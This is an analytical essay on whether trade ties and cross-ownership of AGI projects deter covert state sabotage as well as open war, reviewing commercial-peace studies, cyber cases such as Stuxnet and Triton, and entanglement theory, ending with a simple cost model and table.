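# Does economic interdependence deter covert sabotage as well as open war?

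## What does it mean for economic ties to deter sabotage?

The commercial peace is the claim that economic ties make armed conflict between states less likely. War interrupts trade, frightens investors and stops factories that rely on foreign parts, so a government whose country does a lot of business with a rival has a reason to settle quarrels without fighting. The argument is mostly about open conflict, where everybody knows who attacked whom.

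Governments also attack each other in secret by damaging equipment, corrupting data or disrupting computer networks, then deny it or say nothing. A state that would lose billions by starting a war may lose nothing by damaging a rival's laboratory if nobody can prove it was responsible. The victim has no obvious culprit to stop trading with, and the loss of one laboratory does not by itself interrupt trade between two large economies. So the case for the commercial peace may apply only partly to hidden attacks, or not at all.

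One proposal for easing the race between countries to build advanced AI is to use trade, shared supply chains and cross-ownership to give rivals a reason not to attack each other's projects. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2025) makes the case for cross-ownership in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*. He proposes that companies developing artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do) sell shares worldwide. In his worked example, a single American company, "AGI Corp", takes investment from foreign governments and their citizens, including those of strategic rivals, perhaps with a cap of around 20% for any one country. The rivals would get a share of the profits and some votes, which would give them an alternative to competing at all costs or "resorting to desperate acts of sabotage".

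Bostrom expects that a country such as China might run its own AGI projects even with a large holding in the American one, and he suggests only that the holding could make those projects somewhat less urgent or smaller. Shares are also just one way of giving other countries a stake. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, by Clare, Manning and Dennis, lists resources and access as well as profits among the benefits of AI that countries might share. A rival theory of deterrence, which *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) calls Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, relies on the threat of sabotage itself to hold countries back.

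### Ties and secrecy

Two countries are economically interdependent when each would lose something valuable if their trade, investment or supply links broke. In AI hardware, for example, the United States dominates the most advanced processors and cloud computing, as Zhang (2026) describes, while China controls much of the world's capacity for processing rare earths, the metals that advanced manufacturing needs. Both would suffer from a break. If only one side would suffer, the other would have leverage and little reason to be cautious. Zhang adds that both governments increasingly see these dependencies as bargaining leverage. In the commercial peace argument, economic ties instead discourage conflict because both sides would lose from it.

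Cross-ownership means that rivals hold financial stakes in each other's firms or projects. For example, a Chinese state fund might own shares in an American AI company while an American pension fund owned shares in a Chinese one. Bostrom's AGI Corp creates stakes in only one direction. Its foreign shareholders would have some reason to spare the American project, but the American government would gain no matching reason to spare a Chinese project in which Americans owned nothing. Bostrom does allow for versions with several companies in several host countries, which could give each side a stake in the other's projects.

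A covert action is an operation whose sponsor intends to stay hidden or unacknowledged. The act can be visible, as an assassination is. *Grey is the new black* (Cormac and Aldrich, 2018) traces the classic formula to a 1948 American directive, which described operations planned so that outsiders would not see the government's responsibility and the government could plausibly deny it if the operation were discovered. The American effort to influence that year's Italian elections is an early example.

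A covert operation is deniable if a government can officially deny responsibility for it, even when others suspect or know who was responsible. Deniability is a weaker condition than secrecy, and Cormac and Aldrich argue that people confuse the two. They write that many covert actions are apparent but not acknowledged. Russia, for example, at first denied intervening in Ukraine in 2014, but the denial was unconvincing. They also argue that the target often knows who is behind an operation, and that some operations work only because the target knows.

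The laboratory that nobody can prove a rival damaged is a case of perfect secrecy, which is one end of a range. At the other end, the victim and its allies know who attacked, and the attacker merely declines to admit it. Cases in between depend on attribution, which means establishing who carried out or sponsored an attack with enough confidence to act on it. A government may be confident enough to protest privately but not to impose a public trade embargo, or it may be unwilling to reveal the evidence needed to justify one.

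### Theft, access and damage

Hidden operations differ in what they do to the target, and three kinds need separate names.

Espionage means taking information without permission while leaving the target working. In 2014, for example, the United States indicted five Chinese military officers on charges of stealing intellectual property through computer networks. The political scientist Joseph Nye discusses the case in an essay on deterring China.

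Pre-positioning means gaining and keeping access to a system to be able to disrupt it later. In a longer article, *Deterrence and Dissuasion in Cyberspace* (2017), Nye mentions reports that Russia and China had placed malicious software in the American power grid, though the power supply was not disrupted.

Sabotage is deliberately damaging, disrupting or corrupting a rival's assets or work. The standard example is Stuxnet, a computer virus that came to light in 2010 and led to the destruction of more than 1,000 Iranian centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. Nye notes that observers widely attributed it to the United States and Israel.

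American law makes a related distinction between covert action and spying, even when both are secret. It defines covert action as activity to influence political, economic or military conditions abroad, and excludes activity whose main purpose is to gather intelligence, according to *Covert Action and Clandestine Activities of the Intelligence Community* (DeVine, 2022), a guide for the US Congress. The law also excludes "traditional military activities", some of which are secret too. Congressional committees use this second exclusion to divide up oversight, but it makes little difference to the target of sabotage.

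Espionage, pre-positioning and sabotage are easy to define separately but much harder to tell apart inside a computer network. Suppose that an intelligence service steals an engineer's password and enters the machines on which a foreign company is training an AI model. It copies the company's code and the model's weights, the numbers that store what the model has learned. This is espionage, because the service has taken information without damaging anything. Before leaving, it installs a small hidden program so that it can get back in after the engineer changes the password. The service might use that program to copy more files, but it could also use it to return in a crisis and halt the machines. If the service keeps the access for that second purpose, it is pre-positioning, even though the program is the same. If the service later uses the program to erase the saved copies of the model,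 or to alter the training data slightly so that the model performs worse and nobody can work out why, it has committed sabotage.

If the company finds the hidden program before anything has gone wrong, it knows that somebody can get in, and perhaps that they have copied files, but it doesn't know what the access is for. The intruder's own government may not have decided that yet. Nye says it is sometimes difficult to tell in advance whether an intruder has planted code for espionage or for sabotage. According to a roundtable from ISSF, a forum for scholars of international security, which draws on a book by the political scientist Ben Buchanan, software that spies use can easily serve for an attack. According to an article from the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, officials in the victim's government could see the intrusion as the prelude to an attack, perhaps an imminent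 one, or as a contingency measure that need not worry them. Their interpretation is likely to depend on how far they trust the other country, how critical the network is, and how dangerous they think intrusions are in general.

Accidents can also make espionage hard to distinguish from sabotage. In an interview with Defense One (2017), Buchanan discussed a 2012 outage that cut Syria off from the internet. Edward Snowden, the former American intelligence contractor, has said that spies caused it by mistake while trying to collect information. Buchanan cautioned that it is hard to know whether the story is true. If it is, espionage had the effect of sabotage without anyone intending it.

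All this limits what anyone can learn from a list of intrusions. Trading partners also have different incentives for theft and sabotage. A country that steals a partner's designs still has a working partner to buy from and sell to, so economic ties could strongly discourage sabotage without discouraging theft.

### Deterrence

Nye defines deterrence as getting others to hold back from an act because they believe the harm to themselves would outweigh any benefit they could expect. Because deterrence works through belief, dependence on a rival will not deter a government that overlooks it. A government may also hold back unnecessarily because it exaggerates its dependence.

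An attacker can expect sabotage not to be worthwhile for several reasons. One is punishment, which means that the victim retaliates, though not necessarily in kind. It may respond to a computer attack with diplomatic, economic or military measures. Another is denial, which means that the attack fails or achieves too little because the target has good defences or can recover quickly. For example, an AI company that keeps offline copies of its models can restore them if an attacker erases the originals.

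Economic ties can also deter sabotage because the attacker would share in the damage. Even if the attack succeeds and nobody retaliates, the attacker can end up worse off because it has destroyed something it was benefiting from. Nye calls the interdependence that produces such losses entanglement. A government that owned a tenth of a foreign AI company would bear a tenth of any fall in the company's value, even if the company never found out who sabotaged it.

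Economic ties have no obvious part in denial. They can matter to punishment, because a victim can cut off trade and investment, and they can also mean that the attacker loses directly from the damage it does. Secrecy can reduce the expected loss from punishment, but it doesn't change the direct loss. Suppose, hypothetically, that a break in trade would cost a country $200 billion. If it attacks openly and the break is certain to follow, its expected loss from punishment is the full $200 billion. If it attacks in secret, and the victim has a one in twenty chance of identifying it and would break off trade only in that case, the expected loss from punishment drops to $10 billion. The direct loss from damage to a single laboratory could be very small, depending on what the attacker owns or buys there.

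Some scholars would keep the word deterrence for threats of punishment, or for punishment and denial together, and would call restraint from one's own losses something else. Nye treats this as mainly a semantic question, and it seems right to follow him, since a government may leave a laboratory alone for fear of its own losses without anyone having threatened it. (He also counts norms, the reputational and moral costs of doing what others condemn, as a further means of dissuasion.)

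A harder difficulty is that the attacker is usually a large organisation. Nye observes that Iran's Revolutionary Guards and its foreign ministry may have quite different ideas of acceptable risk. The people who plan sabotage may not be responsible for exports, and a loss to the finance ministry restrains the planners only if somebody makes them take it into account.

### Three claims that need separate evidence

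People who say that economic ties keep rivals from attacking each other may mean that ties prevent war, that they prevent covert attacks, or that they limit how far covert attacks go. These claims are largely independent, though easy to confuse, and evidence for one can be irrelevant to another.

The claim that economic ties prevent war would be supported if pairs of countries with a lot to lose economically fought less often than pairs with little to lose, when the pairs were otherwise alike in distance, alliances and military strength. The claim would be weakened if the difference disappeared once researchers allowed for such factors, or if peace usually came before trade. None of these findings would bear directly on sabotage.

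If economic ties prevent covert sabotage, governments should sabotage close economic partners less than other rivals they have as much motive and ability to harm. Records of officials dropping a sabotage plan because it would hurt their own economy would be stronger evidence, since they would also show why the government held back. Equal rates of sabotage against both groups would count against the claim, and sabotage that became more common as ties deepened would count against it more strongly. Trade could still prevent war while encouraging sabotage, because a government that finds war too expensive may turn to sabotage as a cheaper way to hurt a rival.

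This claim is much harder to test than the one about war, because wars can't be hidden and researchers can count only the covert operations that have come to light. If governments work harder to hide attacks on partners they cannot risk offending, fewer of those attacks will be known even if no fewer occur. Theft is poor evidence either way, for the reason already given. An intruder that has never used its hidden access may be holding back for economic reasons, or may not yet have had occasion to use it.

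*Ties limit how severe hidden attacks are.* This could be true even if ties prevent none of them. Economic partners might spy on each other constantly and occasionally disrupt something small, but avoid damage that would spread through a shared economy or force the victim to respond. It would support the claim if a government wiped computers in a country with which it hardly trades but only copied files in a country that buys a large part of its exports, provided the two countries were about equally worth damaging and equally able to hit back. Equally severe attacks on both would count against it.

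If a state's attacks were mild against everyone, that would show very little about whether economic ties deter sabotage, because the restraint could also come from fear of military escalation, good defences, or the technical difficulty of doing serious damage through a network. Nye raises this problem when he discusses the crippling attack on American infrastructure that officials had warned of for years and that had not come when he wrote. He says it is always difficult to establish whether deterrence explains such an absence, and that doing so takes a careful reconstruction of what would have happened otherwise.

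## What does the evidence that trade prevents war measure?

Nearly all the statistical evidence that trade prevents war is about open military confrontations. Researchers compare pairs of countries year by year to test whether the pairs that traded more confronted each other less. France and Germany, for example, count as one observation in 1905 and another in 1906.

### How a typical study works

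In the conference paper *Causes of Peace*, Oneal and Russett (2001) applied this design to data on almost 10,000 pairs of countries from 1885 to 1992. Oneal, Russett and Berbaum (2003) published the journal version under the same title.

Oneal and Russett measure how much a country depends on a trading partner by adding its imports from and exports to that partner and dividing the total by the country's GDP. Each pair of countries has two such figures, because the same trade is a larger share of a smaller economy. If a $10 trillion economy and a $200 billion economy trade $10 billion, the trade is worth 0.1% of GDP to the first and 5% to the second. Oneal and Russett use the lower figure because they expect peace to depend mostly on the country with less to lose.

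They also allow for other things that affect both trade and fighting. Neighbours, for example, trade a lot and have more to fight about, so a simple comparison could make trade look dangerous. Their statistical model adjusts for distance, shared borders, alliances, military strength, how democratic the two countries are, and how many international organisations they both belong to. It then estimates the difference trade makes between pairs of countries that are otherwise alike.

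For a hypothetical pair of neighbours with little trade, no alliance and no recent disputes, they put the chance of a fatal dispute at 0.86% a year. A dispute is fatal if at least one member of either side's armed forces dies. If the pair traded more than about 90% of neighbouring pairs do, the chance would fall to 0.58%, a reduction of 32%. The chance of any dispute, fatal or not, would fall by about a fifth, from 2.0% to 1.6%. Trade at that level equals only 1.25% of the less dependent country's GDP, so most pairs in the data have fairly weak trade ties.

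Democracy has a much larger estimated effect, an 86% reduction in fatal disputes. *The Kantian Peace*, an earlier paper by the same two authors, reported that trade made disputes less likely and that the benefits of trade and democracy weren't confined to the Cold War.

### What counts as a dispute

The outcome in most of these studies is the militarized interstate dispute, as recorded in successive versions of the Correlates of War Project's *Militarized Interstate Disputes (v5.0)*. An incident counts only if one state threatens, displays or uses military force against another and directs that force "explicitly" at the other state's government, representatives, armed forces, property or territory. Coders look for deliberate, overt acts that a government has authorised.

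Pre-positioning doesn't meet this rule, and neither does espionage, because copying files involves no military force. Sabotage usually doesn't meet it either, because the tool is often a computer program or a bribed employee, and the sponsor tries to avoid directing anything explicitly at anyone. Stuxnet destroyed equipment in Iran, but it would be hard to count under a rule written for gunboats and troop movements.

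By contrast, the dataset includes some very minor quarrels. Oneal and Russett mention that Peru sent its navy several times to seize American fishing boats in waters it claimed. The coders scored this as a use of force, four on a five-point scale, although there was little risk of the two countries fighting.

The rule may include some deniable attacks. If soldiers without insignia cross a border and reporters work out whose soldiers they are, a coder could reasonably record a use of force even if their government denies it. But the data would then include covert operations only if they were exposed.

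Even open incidents can go unrecorded. Oneal and Russett point out that the coders draw on Western news media, which would report small-arms fire across a border in Western Europe but might well miss it in Africa. This is one reason they look at fatal disputes separately. Counting only fatal disputes makes the data more reliable but even less relevant to sabotage, which can do enormous damage without killing a soldier.

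Coders also disagree about publicly visible incidents. In *Gibler-Miller-Little (GML) MID Data*, Gibler, Miller and Little changed more than 72% of an earlier version of the dataset to better fit the project's own rules. They suggest dropping 373 disputes, almost 15% of the total, including 19 for which they could find no source. A dataset by Gibler and Miller (2023) breaks disputes down into single events, but it applies the same basic rule, so covert action is no easier to find in it.

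### Fewer disputes, or more?

Researchers don't agree that trade reduces even open disputes. Barbieri (1996), in *Economic Interdependence*, studied pairs of countries from 1870 to 1938, with 14,341 yearly observations, 270 disputes and 14 wars. She found that low to moderate economic ties seemed to reduce disputes, while extensive ties made them more likely. She also found that extensive ties had no effect on whether pairs went to war, but this is weak evidence because the data included only 14 wars.

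Part of the disagreement may come from how researchers measure dependence. Barbieri measures trade with a partner as a share of a country's total trade, while Oneal and Russett measure it as a share of GDP. A poor, closed country with a GDP of $100 billion might have only $2 billion of foreign trade, half of it with one neighbour. Its dependence on that neighbour would be 50% by Barbieri's measure and 1% by Oneal and Russett's. If countries like this are unusually prone to conflict, Barbieri's measure will make trade look dangerous and Oneal and Russett's may not.

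Gartzke, Li and Boehmer (2001), in *Investing in the Peace*, suspect that Barbieri's measure explains her result. They also cite Oneal and Russett's finding that more trade is associated with more conflict only among "nonrelevant" pairs of countries, roughly those that are far apart and include no major power. That seems a fair reason to lean towards the view that trade reduces conflict, though other studies suggest that the effect varies. Baum and Beck (2000), in *Trade and Conflict in the Cold War Era*, found that more trade sometimes went with more disputes and sometimes with fewer. Hegre (2004), in *Size Asymmetry, Trade, and Militarized Conflict*, concluded that trade most clearly reduces the incentive to fight when the two countries are similar in size.

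Researchers also disagree about whether leaders' expectations about trade matter. The political scientist Dale Copeland argues that trade restrains a government only if it expects the trade to continue, since a country about to lose its market has little left to protect. Oneal and Russett tested this and found that the chance of a fatal dispute was 0.61% for pairs of countries whose trade had been rising and 0.55% for pairs whose trade had been falling, a small difference in the opposite direction to Copeland's prediction. But the past trend is only a rough guide to what leaders expect. A government that knew its rival was planning an embargo would expect trade to fall even after years of growth.

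Gartzke, Li and Boehmer accept that economic ties are associated with peace, but they reject the usual explanation that countries avoid fighting because they would lose trade. They begin by asking why wars happen at all. Suppose two states are competing over $100, each has an even chance of winning, and fighting would cost each of them $20. Each can expect $30 from a fight ($50 minus $20), so both would do better with any split that gives each side more than $30. It seems they should always be able to find one.

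Two states may fail to find a settlement they both prefer to war because neither knows how much the other is willing to suffer. A state that war would hurt badly has good reason to pretend otherwise, so its rival may doubt what it says. Making war more harmful doesn't solve this problem. If one side has more to lose, the other can demand more, but it still has to guess how much more.

Gartzke, Li and Boehmer argue that economic ties help because they let governments prove they are serious without fighting. A government that threatens or imposes sanctions also harms its own economy, which a bluffing government would be reluctant to do. Economists and political scientists call such an act a costly signal. Investment matters as well as trade, because investors quickly withdraw their money when a conflict looms. When the researchers added measures of financial and monetary ties to an existing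 statistical model, these were typically significant, while the standard measures of trade had a marginal effect or no statistically significant effect.

Much of the peace that comes from economic ties may depend on each side seeing what the other does. A state that secretly disables a rival's computers may be trying to slow the rival down rather than to prove anything to it. In that case, better signalling would do little to make the attack unnecessary.

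### Severe and mild conflict

The studies that come closest to addressing covert sabotage separate severe conflict from mild conflict. If economic ties made severe conflict rarer and mild conflict more common, we might expect sabotage to become more common too, but this depends on what the researchers count as mild.

Crescenzi (2003), in *Economic Exit, Interdependence, and Conflict*, presents a theory and a statistical test. He starts with exit costs, meaning what a country loses if it has to replace a trading partner with its next best option. These costs can be low even when two countries trade a lot. When President Carter threatened to stop selling grain to the Soviet Union, for example, the Soviets could buy it elsewhere.

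His theory is a game between two governments. The challenger wants something, such as territory or a change of policy, and can demand it while threatening to break off trade. If the target refuses, the challenger must either back down and lose face or carry out the threat. If the challenger breaks off trade, the target gets one more chance to give in, and a second refusal leads to military conflict.

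The target has to decide how much lost trade it can bear. Suppose that what the challenger wants is worth 100 to the target, that fighting would cost the target 20, and that each side has an even chance of winning. If the target fights, it can expect to keep 50, minus the 20 cost of fighting, so holding out is worth 30 to it before it counts the lost trade. Crescenzi calls this figure the exit cost threshold. It equals (1 − p)V − c, where p is the challenger's chance of winning, V is the value of the thing in dispute to the target, and c is the target's cost of fighting. The challenger's threshold is pV − c, where V and c are the challenger's own value and cost.

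If losing the trade would cost the target more than it could bear, it gives in as soon as the challenger makes a demand. Crescenzi treats these threats and concessions as low-level conflict. If the target could bear the loss but the challenger couldn't, the challenger makes no demand and there is no conflict. If both could bear it, trade does nothing to stop the dispute from becoming military. Crescenzi therefore predicts that a more dependent target will face more low-level conflict, and that higher exit costs on either side will make high-level conflict less likely.

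He tested this on seven rich democracies (Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States) between 1966 and 1992. To estimate exit costs, he multiplied a partner's share of a country's trade by a measure of how poorly the country could adjust its imports when prices changed. He took his conflict data from the World Events Interaction Survey, which researchers compiled by coding political events from news reports. He sorted its 61 types of event into high-level conflict, low-level conflict and everything else.

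The results mostly matched the theory. When the target had higher exit costs, low-level conflict was more likely and high-level conflict was less likely. Both results were statistically significant. The challenger's exit costs had no clear effect on either kind of conflict.

This test provides limited evidence. It has only 40 observations, one for each direction of each pair of countries. France and Italy drop out as a pair because they shared a single set of price estimates. None of these countries fought a war with another during the period, so the study can't show whether economic ties prevent war, as Crescenzi says. He also couldn't use most of the usual control variables.

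The two main results may not be independent either. Crescenzi recorded the most severe level of conflict that each country directed at the other over the whole 27 years. A country that made one military threat therefore seems to have counted as a case of high-level conflict, however many economic threats it also made. If so, anything that made military threats rarer would move cases into the low-level group, even if economic threats became no more common. But he reports similar results when he used the average level of conflict instead.

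News coverage could also distort the comparison. The United States and Japan appear in Crescenzi's event data more than 700 times, while Canada and Germany appear on only five days. Reporters pay more attention to large economic relationships, so they're more likely to notice minor quarrels in them. Aizenman, Desbordes and Saadaoui (2026), in *Bilateral Conflict Risk and Trade*, encountered a related problem in GDELT, a much larger collection of news events. The blog Econbrowser, in *Quantifying Trade Destruction from Bombs & Bullets vs. Taxes and Sanctions*, quotes their explanation that GDELT often classifies routine dealings as hostile. This exaggerates hostility between allies that trade heavily, because they dominate the news.

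Still, others besides Crescenzi have found this pattern. Gartzke, Li and Boehmer cite an earlier paper by Gartzke and Dong-Joon Jo, which found that pairs of liberal states had fewer militarized conflicts than other pairs but more nonmilitarized ones. A 2004 article by the political scientist Jon Pevehouse, on interdependence theory and the measurement of conflict, also used event data to study conflict below the level of military disputes. It found that trade made at least some conflict more likely but limited how often conflict happened.

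Barbieri's result does not belong on this list. She found more disputes and no effect on war, but her disputes involve military threats, displays or force, which Crescenzi would classify as high-level conflict. He would expect dependence to make them rarer, as would Oneal and Russett, who found fewer disputes of all kinds. The upper limit of mild conflict therefore differs between these studies, and a claim that trade makes mild conflict more common could refer to sanctions in one study and naval threats in another.

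None of these definitions includes secret attacks. Crescenzi defines low-level conflict as nonmilitary threats, demands and actions that aim to change the status quo, such as imposing sanctions, halting negotiations or breaking agreements, and he has no category for covert action. In his theory, the target must know who is making a demand in order to give in to it, but sabotage by an unknown attacker usually comes with no demand.

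An event dataset might still record a covert operation after someone exposed it, but perhaps misleadingly. If the United States accused China of hacking, a coder working from the news report could easily record an American accusation against China and no Chinese action against the United States. The victim would then appear to have started the conflict. So although Crescenzi's results make it plausible that economic partners have more low-level conflict, they are not evidence that partners sabotage each other more.

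### Does trade bring peace, or peace trade?

Even for open conflict, it is hard to show that trade causes peace. Companies avoid doing business where they expect fighting, and governments restrict trade with countries they distrust. Hostile countries would therefore trade less with each other than friendly ones do, even if trade had no effect on whether they fought.

Oneal and Russett tried to deal with this by using the order of events. Their model for fatal disputes includes each pair's disputes and trade over the previous seven years. If past trade helps to predict a new dispute even after the model accounts for past disputes, they treat this as a sign that trade has an effect of its own. They found such a sign, but also found that disputes reduced trade, so the influence seems to run both ways.

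Critics had used a simpler method, controlling for how long each pair of countries had been at peace. In one well-known analysis, the effect of trade was no longer statistically significant with this control. Oneal and Russett reply that the control can hide a real effect, because trade may be one reason the pair has stayed at peace. This objection is reasonable, but looking at the order of events has a weakness too. Companies and governments can see trouble coming, so trade may fall several years before a conflict without helping to cause it.

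A better test would use changes in trade that had nothing to do with politics. Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The "Peace Dividend" of International Trade*, look for such changes in the spread of air freight from 1962 to 2014. Air freight became much cheaper over this period, which helped some pairs of countries far more than others. *How Trade Reduces the Risk of War*, a summary that one of the study's authors co-wrote for the American think tank CSIS, gives the example of Lithuania and Iraq. The sea route between them is about 14,000 kilometres, but the direct air route is under 3,000. Germany and Norway already had a short sea route, so planes made little difference to them.

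The researchers can therefore ask whether conflict fell more between pairs like Lithuania and Iraq, where planes could increase trade most, than between pairs like Germany and Norway. They estimate that doubling the trade between two countries reduces their chance of military conflict by roughly 30%. A pair with a 1% chance of conflict in a given year would then have about a 0.7% chance. The conflicts that still happened were also less intense.

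They found a similar effect when the Soviet Union opened its airspace in 1985, which shortened flights between Western Europe and East Asia and raised trade between the countries affected. In *Atlantic Trade and the Decline of Conflict in Europe*, Ahsan, Panza and Song take a comparable approach to the years from 1640 to 1850. They use changes in Atlantic winds and tropical cyclones to isolate the effect of trade with the New World, and conclude that this trade helped make Europe more peaceful.

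The air freight study is stronger evidence than a simple comparison of pairs of countries that trade a lot with pairs that don't. It still relies on the assumption that better planes affected conflict only through trade. Planes also carry tourists, diplomats and soldiers, who could affect the chance of conflict too. Feng and colleagues report that their result holds up against many alternative explanations. If it does, there is now quite good evidence that trade reduces open military conflict, at least on average.

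### Trade between enemies

The commercial peace argument also assumes that countries lose their trade when they fight. The political scientist Mariya Grinberg has shown that states often keep trading with their enemies during wars. In her account, governments cut off goods that the enemy could quickly turn into military strength, but they often let other trade continue, especially if their own economy needs it.

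Gartzke, Li and Boehmer cite similar evidence from Katherine Barbieri and Jack Levy. Oneal and Russett accept that trade between countries at war was fairly common in earlier centuries, but they argue that modern governments are better at stopping it. Their own estimates suggest that conflict greatly reduces trade without ending it. In the year after a fatal dispute begins, trade is 33% lower than it would otherwise have been, and a year later still 26% lower. For disputes of all kinds, the loss is 19% in the first year and about 3% in the second.

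This makes the threat of lost trade weaker than it appears. A government that expects to keep two thirds of its trade after soldiers have died has less reason to avoid fighting than one that expects to lose all of it. It has even less to fear from an attack that nobody notices, because foreign companies and the foreign government would have nothing to react to. The effect of an attack that people notice but can't trace is harder to judge. A series of unexplained explosions might drive investors out of the victim's country, but not necessarily out of the attacker's.

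Aizenman, Desbordes and Saadaoui found that military conflict and hostility over trade both greatly reduced trade, while routine diplomatic hostility had no effect. A quiet protest about a suspected intrusion might well count as routine diplomatic hostility, in which case an attacker could be caught and still lose very little trade.

### What these data can show about hidden attacks

A dataset of militarized disputes can count a year in which one government secretly wrecks another's equipment as peaceful, just like a year in which nothing happens. Oneal and Russett's estimate that the yearly risk of a dispute falls from 2.0% to 1.6% would mean four fewer disputes a year among 1,000 pairs of countries. In those four cases, the governments might have settled or let the matter drop, or one of them might have turned to sabotage instead. The estimate would be the same either way, so it can't show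 whether there was any substitution, meaning a shift from open to covert means.

Theoretical models of trade and war often leave out covert sabotage. Mayer, Méjean and Thoenig (2025), in *The Fragmentation Paradox*, model a dispute between the United States and China that ends either in a diplomatic settlement or in open war. They assume a conventional war that destroys workers and capital, lowers productivity and disrupts trade. They estimate that the growth of trade since the 1990s has increased the combined losses the two countries would suffer in such a war, and so made it less likely. They warn that American tariffs on Chinese goods could raise the risk again. But covertly damaging a single laboratory would cause few of the losses in their model.

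The research gives some indirect reason to expect fewer hidden attacks between trading partners. Countries at war also sabotage each other, so if trade prevents a war, it prevents the sabotage that would have come with it. According to the CSIS summary, Feng and colleagues also found that more trade made two governments less likely to regard each other as threatening rivals. A government that doesn't see another country as a threat has less reason to attack it, openly or covertly. The finding about rivalry is probably the most relevant result in the literature, but it concerns a motive for sabotage, not sabotage itself. Testing whether trading partners sabotage each other less requires records of hidden attacks, and the statistical studies that use such records are mostly about attacks on computer networks.

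## How could economic ties restrain or encourage a hidden attack?

Economic ties can make a hidden attack expensive for the attacker in two ways. The attacker may share in the damage (a blowback cost), or the victim may identify the attacker and cut trade or investment (a retaliation cost). Secrecy reduces only the retaliation cost.

Economic ties can also make hidden attacks more likely. They may make an open attack so expensive that a government turns to sabotage instead, and they may give the saboteur a way into the target.

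### Losing without getting caught

In *Deterrence and Dissuasion in Cyberspace*, Nye argues that entanglement loses little of its deterrent effect when attacks are hard to attribute. A government that would lose something valuable by attacking may hold back even if it would never be caught. Norms depend more on attribution, because an attack damages a state's reputation only if others suspect it was responsible.

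Nye's main example is a Chinese cyberattack on the American power grid. If the attack did great damage to the American economy, it would also damage China's, because the two economies depend on each other. American shops without power would order fewer Chinese goods, whether or not anybody knew who was behind the attack. Nye also quotes Michael Hayden, a former head of the CIA, who said he wasn't really worried about a competitor like China doing catastrophic damage to infrastructure, and worried more about weaker states with nothing to lose. Nye thinks entanglement might not restrain North Korea much, because it has few ties to the world economy.

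But Nye concedes that a precise attack on a minor economic target might do little direct harm to the attacker if nobody retaliates. This concession is important because a government rarely needs to black out another country to set back one of that country's projects. Ruining an experiment or corrupting a dataset in a single laboratory is much more like attacking a minor economic target than attacking the power grid.

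He suggests that states may still hold back for a broader reason. The Chinese Communist Party's legitimacy depends heavily on economic growth, which increasingly depends on the internet, so Chinese leaders have a general interest in keeping the internet stable. This looks like a weak restraint on any one attack, because a single quiet act of sabotage would hardly affect that stability, and the attacker would get all the benefit while sharing the harm with every other country online.

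Nye describes a real case of leaders taking blowback into account. In 2009 the People's Liberation Army wanted the government to sell part of China's large dollar reserves in retaliation for American arms sales to Taiwan. The central bank objected that this would be very costly for China itself, and the government sided with the bank. But the plan was a financial reprisal meant to punish, so there was little point in hiding it. The loss was also unusually easy to foresee, since China owned the assets it would have been dumping on the market. A record of officials dropping a sabotage plan over similar concerns would be strong evidence that economic ties can restrain hidden attacks.

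### Shared systems

If ordinary trade doesn't pass enough of the damage back to the attacker, closer technical links might. In *Conceptualizing Cyber Deterrence by Entanglement*, Brantly (2018) proposes "technical entanglement" as an alternative to building stronger defences or threatening retaliation. It aims to make states depend on each other within cyberspace itself, so that they no longer want to disrupt or degrade each other's systems. For example, if Chinese and American companies used the same cloud computing service, a government that disabled it would also disrupt its own companies, even if nobody identified the attacker.

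Shared systems would discourage theft less than sabotage, since copying a file leaves the service running for everyone. They would restrain sabotage only as long as an attacker couldn't avoid harming its own side. A government planning an attack might quietly move its own companies to another service first, or write a program that damages only one customer's machines.

Nye notes that attackers may not fully understand the network they are attacking and can't be certain how far a program's effects will reach or how long they will last. A cautious government might therefore hold back even if there is only a small chance that the attack would spread to systems the government needs.

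Soesanto (2022), in *Cyber Deterrence Revisited*, rejects entanglement as a deterrent in cyberspace, saying that no example supports it and offering four against it. Long-standing allies spy on each other, as the documents leaked by Edward Snowden showed. Chinese hackers kept stealing from American companies after the 2015 Obama–Xi agreement. Hackers with suspected links to North Korea tried to steal the techniques of security researchers in China, although North Korea's survival depends on good economic relations with Beijing. In 2017, somebody deployed the program Triton against a Saudi oil refinery, Petro Rabigh, and the security firm FireEye concluded with high confidence that a Russian government research institute had supported the intrusion.

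Three of these examples are theft, so they are weak evidence against the idea that entanglement restrains sabotage. But Triton's makers designed it to disable the safety systems of industrial plants, which could cause accidents and injure people. If FireEye was right, Russia targeted a country it wanted to do business with. As evidence of the economic relationship, Soesanto mentions that Moscow sent 30 top executives to a Saudi investment conference.

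This shows that an interest in doing business doesn't always prevent sabotage, but it doesn't show that Russia acted despite standing to lose a lot of money itself. A trade delegation suggests that Russia wanted more business with Saudi Arabia, which isn't the same as depending on it. Russia also exports oil, so it had no obvious reason to fear losing money from an accident at a Saudi refinery.

A thesis by Jasper on American cyber strategy finds that entanglement, like retaliation and denial, lacks the capability, credibility and communication needed to change how attackers behave. This is a fair test for threats, which work only if the other side hears and believes them. It seems less suited to blowback, where an attack harms the attacker's own investments. A government doesn't need to be threatened with that loss, but it does need to notice the risk.

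### Adding up the costs

A simple condition brings blowback and retaliation together. Economic ties deter a hidden attack when

sD + prT > B

Here B is the benefit the attacker expects, D is the damage the attack does, and s is the attacker's share of that damage, so the blowback cost is sD. The victim identifies the attacker with probability p and, if it does, cuts a share r of the economic relationship, which is worth T to the attacker. The expected retaliation cost is therefore prT. The threat of this retaliation is an economic case of what Lindsay and Gartzke (2016), in *Cybersecurity and Cross-Domain Deterrence*, call cross-domain deterrence, which means using threats of one type to discourage behaviour of another, such as promising sanctions in response to a cyberattack.

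This example uses invented numbers, which can be read as billions of dollars. An attack would gain the attacker 12 and do damage of 40, of which the attacker would bear 5%, or 2. The victim has a 50% chance of identifying the attacker and, if it did, would cut a tenth of a relationship worth 100, so the expected cost of retaliation is 5. The attacker's total expected cost is 7, which is less than the gain of 12, so the attack pays.

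| Change from the starting case | Blowback cost | Retaliation cost | Total cost | Outcome when the benefit is 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (s = 0.05, D = 40, p = 0.5, r = 0.1, T = 100) | 2 | 5 | 7 | The attack pays |
| T rises to 200 | 2 | 10 | 12 | The attacker breaks even |
| T rises to 200 and r falls to 0.05 | 2 | 5 | 7 | The attack pays |
| s rises to 0.3 | 12 | 5 | 17 | Ties deter the attack |

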